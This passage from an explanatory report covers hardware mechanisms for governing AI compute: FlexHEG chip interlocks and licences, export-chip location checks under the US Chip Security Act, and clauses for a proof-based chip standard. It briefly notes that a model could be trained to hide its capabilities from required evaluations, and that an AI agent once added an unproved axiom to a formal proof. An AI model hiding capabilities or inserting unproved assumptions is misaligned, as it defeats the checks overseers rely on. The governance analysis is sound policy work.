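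The total is only as accurate as each interlock's count of its own accelerator's work, which might be based on performance counters, instructions or power use. The method can also miss work that never leads to a message, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

For stronger evidence, Petrie and Aarne would have the developer declare each operation as the accelerator performs it, while the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample. They want a guarantee processor about as fast as one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it could check 1 in 192 operations, its chance of missing all of m false ones would be

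> (191/192)^m

For 1,000 false operations, this is about 0.5%. A forbidden training run would probably involve far more, so even light sampling could catch it. But the calculation assumes that the guarantee processor reads the true contents of memory and that the owner cannot predict which operations it will check. Sampling gives strong statistical evidence about what a chip has done, whereas proof-carrying code guarantees, before a program starts, what it will do.

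### Four ways to build it

Petrie and Aarne compare four places to put the checks. Their time estimates date from April 2025.

| Option | Security against the owner | What it costs or requires | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the server's main processors | Produces evidence, but the owner can run other software; weak against physical attack | No new hardware | Near term, for basic logs |
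| Firmware, the built-in code that runs a chip's lower-level functions | Harder to replace, but physical attacks can defeat the signature check | The manufacturer's help and signature | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| Retrofitted hardware | Easier to examine, but also easier to separate from the accelerator | A new component, an enclosure and a secure supply chain | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
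| Hardware integrated into the accelerator | Strongest, because signals stay inside the chip | A redesign by each manufacturer; no upgrade for existing chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips |

The range for integrated hardware combines two estimates. Manufacturers might need one to four years to change all the leading designs. Older accelerators would then remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, if computing power keeps growing at its recent rate.

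The FlexHEG proposal aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, because developers may still be using late-2020s data centres after 2030. By its figures, integrated hardware could not have displaced older chips before the end of 2028, even if manufacturers had started in April 2025. Only a fast firmware or retrofit project could have met the 2027 target.

The FlexHEG proposal gives a target for the added cost to buyers rather than a price for each option. Its rough guess is that a cost increase of 1% to 2% would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if political leaders strongly support the project. It estimates that a major outside development effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. Its estimates for the four parts (an enclosure that reveals tampering, a guarantee processor, a record of operations and automatic rule checks) total roughly 40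 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. That is several times the 11 person-years spent on seL4's first proof, but the cost is small compared with that of a large AI data centre.

A few pieces already existed in 2025. One FlexHEG prototype measured an accelerator's power use in fine detail. The UK AI Security Institute had also piloted confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using existing secure hardware.

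### What each rule would show

The authors discuss many possible rules, of which the following five are representative:

| Rule | What the guarantee processor checks | Why the AI system could still be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | How many FLOPs could have contributed to a model | Better algorithms can make a smaller run just as capable |
| Approved code | Whether an authority has signed this exact model and its safeguards | The authority may have overlooked a danger |
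| Model evaluation | The model's score on a required test | The developer may have trained the model to hide what it can do |
| Cluster size | How many accelerators are connected, and how fast they can exchange data with the outside | A small cluster may run anything |
| Operating licence | Whether the device has a valid signature that hasn't expired | The authority may have misjudged the user |

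None of these rules requires a proof about how an AI system will behave, so they can apply to today's neural networks. But a chip can comply with all of them while the system it runs does harm. Formal proof would still be useful for showing that the guarantee processor applies its rules correctly. Nvidia appears to have formally verified some of the security code on the small processors inside its accelerators.

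A developer could get around a limit on single models by training several neural networks separately, keeping each below the limit, and later combining them into a *mixture of experts*, a system in which each network handles some of the inputs. Petrie and colleagues expect this to harm performance, and would set the limits low enough to allow for it. Regulators could also look for large numbers of similar training runs.

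Misuse is harder to address with a rule about computation. A model that searches a program for security flaws performs the same calculations whether the user wants to repair the program or attack it. FlexHEG could block some kinds of risky biological data or restrict a chip to approved models, but the authors don't expect it to recognise malicious use in general.

### Updates, licences and keys

Rules for AI will need to change faster than hardware, so FlexHEG's guarantee processor would accept updates. The simplest version would check signatures before installing an update, as a phone does, but would require valid signatures from at least k of n authorised parties. A chip could require more signatures for a new set of rules than for a small change to a number, and an update could change who has to sign the next one.

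*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how this might work between states. Each major state or group of states would hold its own private signing key, and the factory would load the matching public keys into every guarantee processor. All the key holders would have to sign any new rule. Each version of the rules would expire after, say, three months, but a majority of key holders could extend it.

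With five approvers, for example, any one could veto a new rule, but it would take three to let the current rules expire, so one state could not stop the world's AI chips by withholding its signature. The drawback of the veto is that the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can become. With more approvers, cautious states would be blocked more often. Aarne and Petrie also consider a supermajority vote, which would prevent a single state from vetoing a rule but would let the others impose rules on a state that objects.

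Expiry dates are necessary because an owner could otherwise ignore an update. A chip would need a fresh licence to keep operating, and the licence would specify the oldest version of the rules the chip may use. Other researchers call a similar scheme *offline licensing*, because the chip needs no internet connection and the owner can deliver the licence by any route. A remote "stop" command would be much weaker, since the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command, whereas a chip without a fresh licence would stop without receiving any message.

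Short licences bring new rules into force quickly but create more work and more chances of a wrongful shutdown. A three-month licence lets an owner avoid a new rule for up to three months. The chip also needs a reliable clock, because if it counted its own processing cycles instead, an owner could leave it idle and save up operating time.

Instead of stopping completely, an expired chip could fall back on a *baseline ruleset*, which might always allow small clusters and models that authorities had already approved. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights for owners. But nobody could force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it might remain open for as long as the chips worked.

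### Designs that rivals can inspect

A state would be reckless to install a rival's device in its data centres if the design were secret, since the device might spy on the data centres or contain a hidden off switch. Under the FlexHEG proposal, the hardware and software would therefore be open source. Secrecy would protect little anyway, because the states most able to attack the system would help run it and know how it works.

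Publication alone might not be enough. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards. They suggest three ways to build trust:

- Experts from rival states review an existing open design, such as OpenTitan or seL4, and demand a reason for each choice.
- The states design a new device together.
- Each side makes its own guarantee processor, and every device contains both. If their outputs differ, the device locks.

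The two-processor version would let each side trust the device without trusting the other side's chip, but it might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's cost. The device would also lock if either processor failed. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure, though each could build its own, with one placed inside the other.

They would also have to check that factories followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose on-site observers, random assignment of chips to testing laboratories and buyers, and a detailed examination of about one finished device in 1,000. If n devices contain a backdoor, the probability that the sample includes at least one of them is

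> 1 − 0.999^n

This probability is 63% for 1,000 devices but only about 10% for 100. Sampling is therefore better at protecting a limit on large training runs than at preventing the theft of a model, because evading the limit would take many altered chips, while stealing a model may take just one. Both probabilities would be lower if examiners sometimes failed to recognise the backdoor when they saw it.

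### Chips and makers outside the system

Millions of accelerators without FlexHEG are already in use. Aarne and Petrie would start with a census based on manufacturers' sales records, then recall some chips to add the new hardware and inspect the sites that hold the rest. They expect good coverage because fairly few companies own most of these chips. They accept that governments could hide some data centres or persuade companies to falsify records.

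FlexHEG cannot stop a country with its own chip factories from making accelerators without it. The proposed remedy is to register and inspect factories and important manufacturing equipment, and to have intelligence agencies search for secret sites. No country currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, so a secret programme would be slower and easier to notice. A state could still leave the agreement openly, but it would need time to build up a stock of unrestricted chips, and others could respond in the meantime.

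The FlexHEG paper doesn't set a threshold for which chips to cover, because it would depend on the policy and the technology at the time. It cites the US export rules of October 2023 as evidence that a workable definition is possible. Smuggling largely replaced legal workarounds to those rules, which suggests that the definition covered the right chips but also that even a good definition needs enforcement.

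Gaming graphics cards are a difficult case because the best ones are not dramatically less powerful than data-centre accelerators. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them. They think that inspectors would notice anyone who bought enough for a frontier training run, and that adding FlexHEG to new cards would do little about the many already in people's homes. Participating states would have to renegotiate the threshold as AI and chips improved.

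### Checking from outside the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) places FlexHEG within a wider set of six "layers" of verification: security features inside AI chips, two kinds of monitoring equipment outside them, and three methods that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence).

One kind of outside equipment is a *network tap*, which intercepts the data that accelerators exchange and compares it with the work the developer has declared. Baker and colleagues give FlexHEG as an example, since an interlock in a network card works this way. The other kind is an analog sensor, such as a power meter. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust, to check the developer's description. They would then compare the total declared work with the sensor readings. If a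 data centre consumed far more power than its declared work should need, the developer would have to explain the difference.

Both sides would examine the taps before installing them, so the inspecting side would have more reason to trust them than features its rival built into an accelerator. Some versions could also work with accelerators already in use. Baker and colleagues see a basic conflict in on-chip checks, because the same chip has to be both fast and secure, but its manufacturer earns money mainly from speed. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a security flaw in finished hardware, so states might have to replace millions of accelerators. External equipment is easier to redesign, but it reveals less about each computation. Researchers still have to work out how to recognise a disguised workload from its network traffic or power use.

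Power meters and passive taps cannot stop a program from running. They could support a treaty in which states punish violations, but a standard like Tegmark and Omohundro's also needs a way to block programs that break the rules. Licences could combine external monitoring with blocking, with inspectors renewing a chip's licence only if the external evidence shows that its owner has followed the rules.

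### The main objections

Whoever controls the licences could use them to shut down a political opponent or a foreign competitor. The FlexHEG proposal would require several states to agree before anyone could disable a device, keep enforcement off personal devices, and guarantee some computing through the baseline ruleset. It also argues that governments would adopt such a system only if they considered AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that they would then impose controls anyway. That may be true, but a chip that needs a licence gives governments much more power than a reporting requirement does. Requiring multiple signatures protects a company from one hostile government but not from several that agree. FlexHEG chips that only produce evidence largely avoid this problem, because their owner can always decline to share the evidence.

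A shared flaw could be even more dangerous. If one state secretly found a way to free its own chips, it could train whatever it liked while its rivals' chips still obeyed the rules, and it could veto any attempt to change those rules. Aarne and Petrie concede that this possibility could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states. They think an agreement based on evidence alone would probably be more stable, because the other side could respond to cheating at once, without first having to unlock its own chips. Their concern applies to any standard under which chips refuse forbidden work.

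A flaw or sabotage could also disable every chip. To reduce this risk, a device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority, so that one faulty processor could neither stop the accelerator nor let it break the rules. An error in the rules themselves would still affect all three.

The performance cost depends mainly on where the interlock sits. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, and they compare this with the speed of Nvidia's H100 accelerator:

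| Data the interlock encrypts | Speed | Share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to the wider network | 128 gigabytes per second | 0.5% |
| Traffic between neighbouring accelerators | 900 gigabytes per second | 3% |
| Traffic between the accelerator and its memory | 3,000 gigabytes per second | 11% |

An interlock in the network card would therefore be cheap, and specialised circuits could reduce the cost further. Repairs may be a bigger problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Technicians cannot easily repair an accelerator if opening its enclosure destroys it. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare accelerators inside each enclosure, which is easier in a rack like the NVL72 than in Google's systems, where one failed chip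 can disrupt the routes between the others.

State-level attackers are the hardest problem, as the FlexHEG proposal acknowledges. A nation state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, according to the proposal, though it cannot estimate the cost per device. It argues that an enclosure only has to make cheating not worthwhile, with help from random inspections, intelligence agencies and rewards for whistleblowers. This is persuasive for a state that wants to cheat in secret, because it would have to alter thousands of devices without leaving marks or provoking a leak. The argument is much weaker for a state that has decided to break the agreement openly. Inspectors and whistleblowers could not deter such a state, because it would no longer care about being discovered. It could put thousands of specialists to work on the enclosures and, once they had a reliable method, unlock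 its accelerators in bulk.

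## The US Chip Security Act: mandating a mechanism before a standard exists

The US Congress is considering a much more modest control than FlexHEG. The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for checking whether someone had diverted them to a forbidden country. Because the bill covers only a chip's location, a chip could comply without ever refusing to run a program. The bill still matters for a hardware standard because it would mandate a security mechanism before anyone has written a standard for one.

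The bill responds to smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain because investigators don't know about schemes they haven't found. *A la caza del chip de IA* (El Español, 2026) describes a recent case in which US authorities arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of servers with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

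### What the bill requires

The bill takes its definition of covered chips from existing export controls, which have categories for advanced processors and the computers that contain them. It applies when someone exports such a product, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A company that trains AI models in an American data centre would have no new duties.

The bill first defined its central term, "chip security mechanism", very loosely. The May 2025 text, published by the House Select Committee on China, defines it as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", which is close to circular. A July 2025 redraft on the House Rules Committee's website added periodic on-site audits as an example. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026),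 includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Rehman counts about four options, including audits, from which the Department of Commerce would choose.

If Commerce chose audits, an exporter could comply by sending people to count chips, so the bill doesn't require a formal proof or any particular hardware. Rehman also objects that "periodic" does not mean random. A firm that knows when the auditors are coming could borrow chips to replace the ones it has sold.

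Commerce would have one year from the bill's enactment to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. The mechanism must enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable", which lets Commerce accept an imperfect method if a better one would be too burdensome. The techniques must also be "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", so a manufacturer could argue that Commerce may not demand a technique that became ready six months after enactment, even though the deadline would still be six months away.

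The bill would leave stronger mechanisms to a second stage. Commerce would have two years to study further mechanisms, and if it found any appropriate, it "may" require them within another two years. Stronger mechanisms could therefore arrive as late as four years after enactment, or not at all. The 2025 version allowed one year for the study and used "shall" instead of "may".

The bill also creates reporting duties. Asianet Newsable, relaying a press release from the Select Committee, describes a duty to share credible information about possible diversion. The March text goes further and calls for a report to Commerce if, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Reports would also cover evidence of tampering.

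That allowance for checks and repairs could determine whether the reports are useful. Suppose a million honestly used chips are abroad, and 1% fail each monthly check because of network faults. Commerce would receive 10,000 false alarms a month. If makers repeated each failed check once and the faults were independent, only 100 would remain. But a firewall that blocked the first check would block the second too, so someone would have to contact the owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for Commerce, has extremely constrained resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

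### From introduction to the defence bill

In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters about plans for a bill to track chips after sale and stop them from starting up without a valid export licence. The bill that Foster, Representative Bill Huizenga and six colleagues introduced on 15 May focused on tracking. Reuters (2025) described it as requiring manufacturers to build in location technology before export, which is stricter than what later versions require. According to its official title in U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the bill directs Commerce "to issue standards" for chip security mechanisms.

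Huizenga drafted an amendment to add the bill to that year's defence legislation (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but it did not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credits technical help from the Trump administration and feedback from industry. Rehman suspects that pressure from industry lengthened the deadlines. That would fit Huizenga's account, but neither source proves it.

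By July, lawmakers were trying to add the bill to the annual National Defense Authorization Act, together with two others on sales of AI chips and of chip-making equipment. This improves a bill's chances, since Congress has passed the defence act every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed for inclusion. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg that negotiators had made minimal changes to the bills, and described the required mechanism as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Congress had not yet published the final text or passed the package. The bills could still be removed, as another chip bill had been a year earlier after opposition from Nvidia and the White House.

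### Locating a chip by signal delay

The most discussed way to track a chip is to time a signal's trip to it and back. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. The random number prevents an owner from preparing replies in advance, and the signature prevents an ordinary computer near the server from answering in the chip's place.

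Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds for each direction, so

> distance ≤ 200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip may be much closer than this limit. Cables rarely follow a straight line, routers hold up traffic, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the limit, so these delays can only make the chip seem further away. The owner can add more delay but cannot make a reply travel faster than light, so a fast reply is good evidence even if nobody trusts the owner. The server can also repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply.

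Suppose an exporter has permission to send chips to Malaysia, and the nearest trusted server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland beyond it. Even if the owner built a radio link, whose signals travel about 300 km per millisecond in air, a 10-millisecond round trip could reach only 1,500 km from the server, still well short of Hainan.

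A reply that took 25 milliseconds would prove very little. The chip could be in Hainan, or in Kuala Lumpur on a poor connection. Adding servers in other places narrows the possibilities, because the chip must lie inside the circle around each one. The result is still an area rather than a point, since two chips in different parts of it could give identical replies.

The method works best far from a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server in the city would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out, which leaves little time for routers and the signature. A regulator would need servers close to the data centres it cared about most. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that setting up such a system would cost under $1 million. It also finds that measuring delay is much less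 precise than GPS but harder to fake. A GPS receiver relies on the signals that reach it, and the owner of the building can broadcast false ones.

### What signal delay misses

A chip that is switched off doesn't reply to the server, whether it is in a warehouse, awaiting repair or on a ship to China. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes this weakness during shipping and storage and suggests combining delay checks with video or on-site inspections. Replies can also get lost, and some data centres block outside connections for good security reasons. If a regulator treats every missing reply as smuggling, it will accuse many honest customers, but if it ignores missing replies, smugglers can evade the check by unplugging the network cable.

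Stolen keys are more dangerous because they let a smuggler convincingly fake a chip's location. A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could load it into a cheap computer in Malaysia, which would send the server fast, correctly signed replies while the chip was used in China. The TEE.fail attack on Intel's attestation keys shows this threat is realistic.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each GPU by measurable features of its hardware instead of a stored key. The method recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. But a regulator would need evidence from far larger tests, since an error rate of 0.1% would misidentify 100 chips in a data centre with 100,000. Someone would also have to test whether an attacker could imitate a fingerprint.

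Even an accurate location does not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run ordinary cloud services for an American company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China. The AI Overwatch Act, the sister bill on chip sales, deals with remote access separately. Location is even less adequate for a compliance standard, because a chip in an approved building could be running any program.

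### CSET's comparison of methods

The most systematic comparison is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They judged five kinds of method by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. One kind, geolocation, has three versions. Feldgoise summarised the results in his interview with Tavenner:

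| Method | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | No |
| Video inspection | No |
| Inventory management software | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | No |
| Geolocation by the networks a chip connects to | No |
| Geolocation by signal delay | Yes |

All the rejected methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. CSET recommends that Commerce initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, though only two currently do.

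To compare physical inspections with signal delay, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay in any scenario. Because nobody knows the true amount of smuggling, a result that holds in every scenario is more convincing than one based on a single guess.

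But inspections have value beyond detections per dollar. A failed delay check gives investigators a lead, while an inspector on site can find out whether the chip is broken or gone. CSET therefore favours signal delay with a few physical inspections. Feldgoise also expects location checks to deter some smugglers by raising their costs, though he thinks the size of that effect is unknowable.

The bill could accept methods that CSET rejects. "Inventory monitoring" would satisfy the final version as Eastland describes it, but CSET found inventory software insufficiently secure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations among the permitted mechanisms, but these are only as reliable as the company that signs them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has defended the company's dealings with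 Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for suspected diversion, by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's count may be right, but a seller has an interest in finding that a large customer's chips are all present.

### Is tracking feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill's requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, according to Newsroom America's account of an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a sponsor of the bill, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. His account is a reason to doubt the association's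 claim, but it is not strong evidence by itself.

Nvidia's products are better evidence. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes optional software that the company was developing in December 2025. The software uses the chips' confidential-computing features and estimates a GPU's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented the resulting product, Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a way for customers to monitor their equipment.

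In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the software if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it announced the same requirement for all "neocloud" customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Eastland reports that the software can track processors' locations for US government audits. Nvidia is using commercial leverage much as the card networks do with payment terminals, but a GPU that a smuggler has already bought can keep working without Nvidia's approval.

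The association and Foster may be talking about different tasks. Software can locate the chips of a customer who installs it and doesn't tamper with it. Nobody has shown publicly that it can locate tens of thousands of chips whose owner wants to falsify their locations. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, concedes that software and firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. It argues that software and firmware would still deter large smuggling projects, which would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. That is plausible if faking each chip's location takes separate physical work, but much less so if one software flaw affects all the chips.

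### Backdoors and lost customers

China objected to tracking before any law required it. At the end of July 2025, its regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulators referred to US lawmakers' calls for tracking and cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia denied having such features. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia's published statement, headed "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

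Tracking a chip and disabling it require different functions. To answer a location check, a chip only has to sign a number, which doesn't give the server control over the chip or access to the owner's data. CAIS Action Fund rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages, and says that companies would hold the location data, with no live feed to the authorities. But a foreign buyer who cannot inspect the firmware has to trust the manufacturer that it has no other functions. The open designs proposed for FlexHEG would help by letting the buyer check what the location software does.

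The distinction may not last. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. This would revive his original idea and bring the law much closer to requiring chips that can block their owners from using them. It would also give Nvidia's customers reason to worry about an actual off switch.

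When lawmakers moved to put the three chip bills into the defence act in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). American opponents worry that buyers will go elsewhere. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman, recalls in Townhall that he voted in 1998 to put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and Congress took nearly 15 years to change the law. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

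The satellite rules and Huawei's sales growth are poor evidence of what a tracking law would do. The satellite rules were much more burdensome than a location check, and Huawei's sales grew before any tracking law existed. Supporters expect the opposite effect. According to the bill's introductory findings, security mechanisms could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. That would benefit buyers, but the findings do not require Commerce to approve any additional shipments.

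### What an open mandate gains and loses

Tiahrt's example is a good argument for leaving the mechanism out of the law. If Congress had required attestation from server processors when Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025, TEE.fail would have broken that mechanism five months later, and replacing it might have taken another act of Congress. Commerce can change a rule more quickly. An open definition also lets regulators start with chips already on sale instead of waiting for manufacturers to redesign them. It probably made a unanimous committee vote easier too, since members didn't have to agree on a technology.

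The drawback is that "reliable" has no fixed meaning. Manufacturers will prefer the cheapest method that Commerce accepts, and the bill does not specify what kind of attacker the method must withstand. One exporter could comply with an annual count of chips and another with an hourly signed reply from each chip, but only the hourly replies would show the government within a day that a chip had stopped responding.

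Aviation regulators limit this problem with DO-178C's objectives, which any method must meet. Commerce could do the same for location checks by turning each of CSET's four criteria into a measurable requirement. The accuracy requirement might be the share of diverted chips a method must detect within a month, and the security requirement might be the minimum cost of faking one chip's location, tested by an outside laboratory. Commerce could then approve a new method as soon as it passed, and withdraw an old one when somebody found a way to fake a location for less than that minimum.

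## What a standard would have to specify

The Chip Security Act would require "reliable" verification and leave regulators to decide what that means. A standard built on proofs would have to be more specific, because a checker can only apply rules that somebody has written out in full. The cases so far suggest that such a standard needs nine clauses. Each has a partial model, though mostly in products whose owners gain less from breaking the rules than the owner of an AI data centre might.

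| Clause | What it must settle | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered devices | Which chips and operating systems, by what measurable threshold | US export rules for advanced chips | The best gaming cards come close to data-centre chips |
| Property to enforce | What the device must and must not do | ETSI's draft for operating systems, which sets protections for each use | No draft requires a formal specification |
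| Threat model | The attacker's access, money, time and sample devices | Attack scores for smart cards | No grade for an owner with 100,000 chips |
| Proof language and checker | The logic, the file format and the checker itself | Proof-carrying code and seL4 | The proof for the CHERIoT-Ibex processor relied on a large commercial tool |
| Link from design to chip | How anyone knows that the factory built the proved design | OpenTitan's public design, FlexHEG's random sampling | A full examination usually destroys the chip |
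| Behaviour on failure | When the device stops, slows down or erases its keys | Paris Metro line 14, where trains stop after a processor error | Nobody has agreed on a tolerable rate of wrongful refusals |
| Updates and revocation | Who can change the rules, and how quickly old ones expire | FlexHEG's multiple signatures and short licences | Rival states have never tried this |
| Evidence and assessor | How much proof and testing, and who judges it | DO-178C's objectives for aircraft software | Makers often choose and pay their own assessors |
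| Duties after a flaw | Who must report, repair or replace, and by when | Compulsory tachograph updates | Replacing accelerators would cost far more |

A weak clause in a standard can undermine a strict one. For example, if the standard allows one person to sign an update to the checker, even the strictest specification offers no protection against that person.

The clause on proofs has the least precedent outside research. It would have to specify the axioms and rules of inference, and include a formal model of each instruction set, since a proof about a program depends on what its instructions do. It should also require the checker to list every axiom a proof uses, a precaution the xv6 researchers took after an AI agent added an unproved one. Very long proofs would need a separate rule, which could let a data centre check a million-line proof once and store the program's hash, so that its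 chips don't have to repeat the check at every start.

Linux already has a rule of this kind for small extension programs called eBPF programs. The kernel accepts only those that its built-in verifier can prove safe, as Pérez-Acle (2026) notes in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. But this verifier is much more complicated than Necula and Lee's five-page checker because it has to find the argument for safety itself.

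### One clause written out

The central clause might read: a covered device may run a program only if its checker has accepted a proof that the program meets the specification for its risk level, and only while the device's licence is current. In notation, for every covered device d, program p and time t:

> Runs(d, p, t) → Check(p, π, S_k) = accept, and t < Expiry(d)

The arrow means "only if". π is the proof delivered with program p, k is the risk level of running p on device d, and S_k is the specification for that level. Expiry(d) is the date the device's latest valid licence runs out.

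Suppose S_k allows a program to send data only to addresses on a list A:

> for every message m that p sends, destination(m) is in A

A program that looks up each address in the list before sending has a short proof. If a programmer leaves out the lookup, the proof fails unless something else in the program guarantees that the address is on the list.

Because the formula covers every moment of a run, a program must stop if its licence lapses halfway. If the device checked the licence only at the start, an owner could begin a year-long training run on the last valid day. The formula also does not require the device to run any program, so a chip that never ran anything would comply. Owners would want a second clause requiring the device to start, within, say, ten seconds, any program with an acceptable proof and a current licence. If the clause said only "eventually", no test of any length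 could show that the maker had broken it.

A standard would also have to define "program." A Python interpreter could carry a valid proof that it stays inside its own memory and still run any script its user typed. A neural network raises the same problem, because its weights determine what it does but the processor treats them as data.

For the clause to hold on a real device, all of the following must be true:

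| Assumption | What could support it |
|---|---|
| The logic is consistent, and the checker accepts only valid proofs | A short checker that separate teams have written independently |
| The formal model of the processor matches its circuit | Proofs like the one for CHERIoT-Ibex |
| The device uses the right risk level | A level fixed in the licence, which the owner cannot change |
| The program that runs is the one the device checked | Proof that nothing can alter the code after the check |
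| Everything that acts as code counts as part of the program | A definition in the standard, or a proof that covers every input |
| No other route leads to the computing circuits | Proof about the circuit, and a review of debug ports, test modes and patches |
| The chip matches its design | Factory inspections and destructive examination of samples |
| Circuits and memory work as the model describes, despite heat, low voltage or repeated reads | Tests, and sensors that stop the chip first |
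| Nobody can alter the chip without setting off its tamper response | Attacks by independent laboratories |
| The clock cannot stop or run backwards | Tests of a protected clock |
| A licence for one device does not work on another | An identity number that the owner cannot rewrite |
| Only authorised signers can issue licences or change the rules | Well-guarded keys, a sound signature method and several required signatures |
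| The signers follow their own procedures | Audits and penalties |

Mathematical proof can establish most of what is needed for the checker, the circuit design and the handling of code. The physical assumptions need tests and inspections, and the assumptions about signers depend on institutions. A device can check a licence with a public key, so the clause itself requires no secret inside the chip. Stealing keys, as in the TEE.fail attack, would let an owner send false reports to an inspector, but would not by itself make the chip run a forbidden program.

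Even if all these assumptions are true, the clause could still do little good. The specification might permit the harm people care about, or developers might do their dangerous work on devices the standard doesn't cover.

### The dispute over specification

Critics of the 2023 proposal have focused on the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to reason from. For example, engineers used formal verification to check the software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, for internal faults, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

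Dickson is most sceptical about proofs involving DNA. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Google's researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped about a millionth of a human brain. Dickson doubts that AI as capable as human experts would close this gap soon, because human experts have worked on it for decades.

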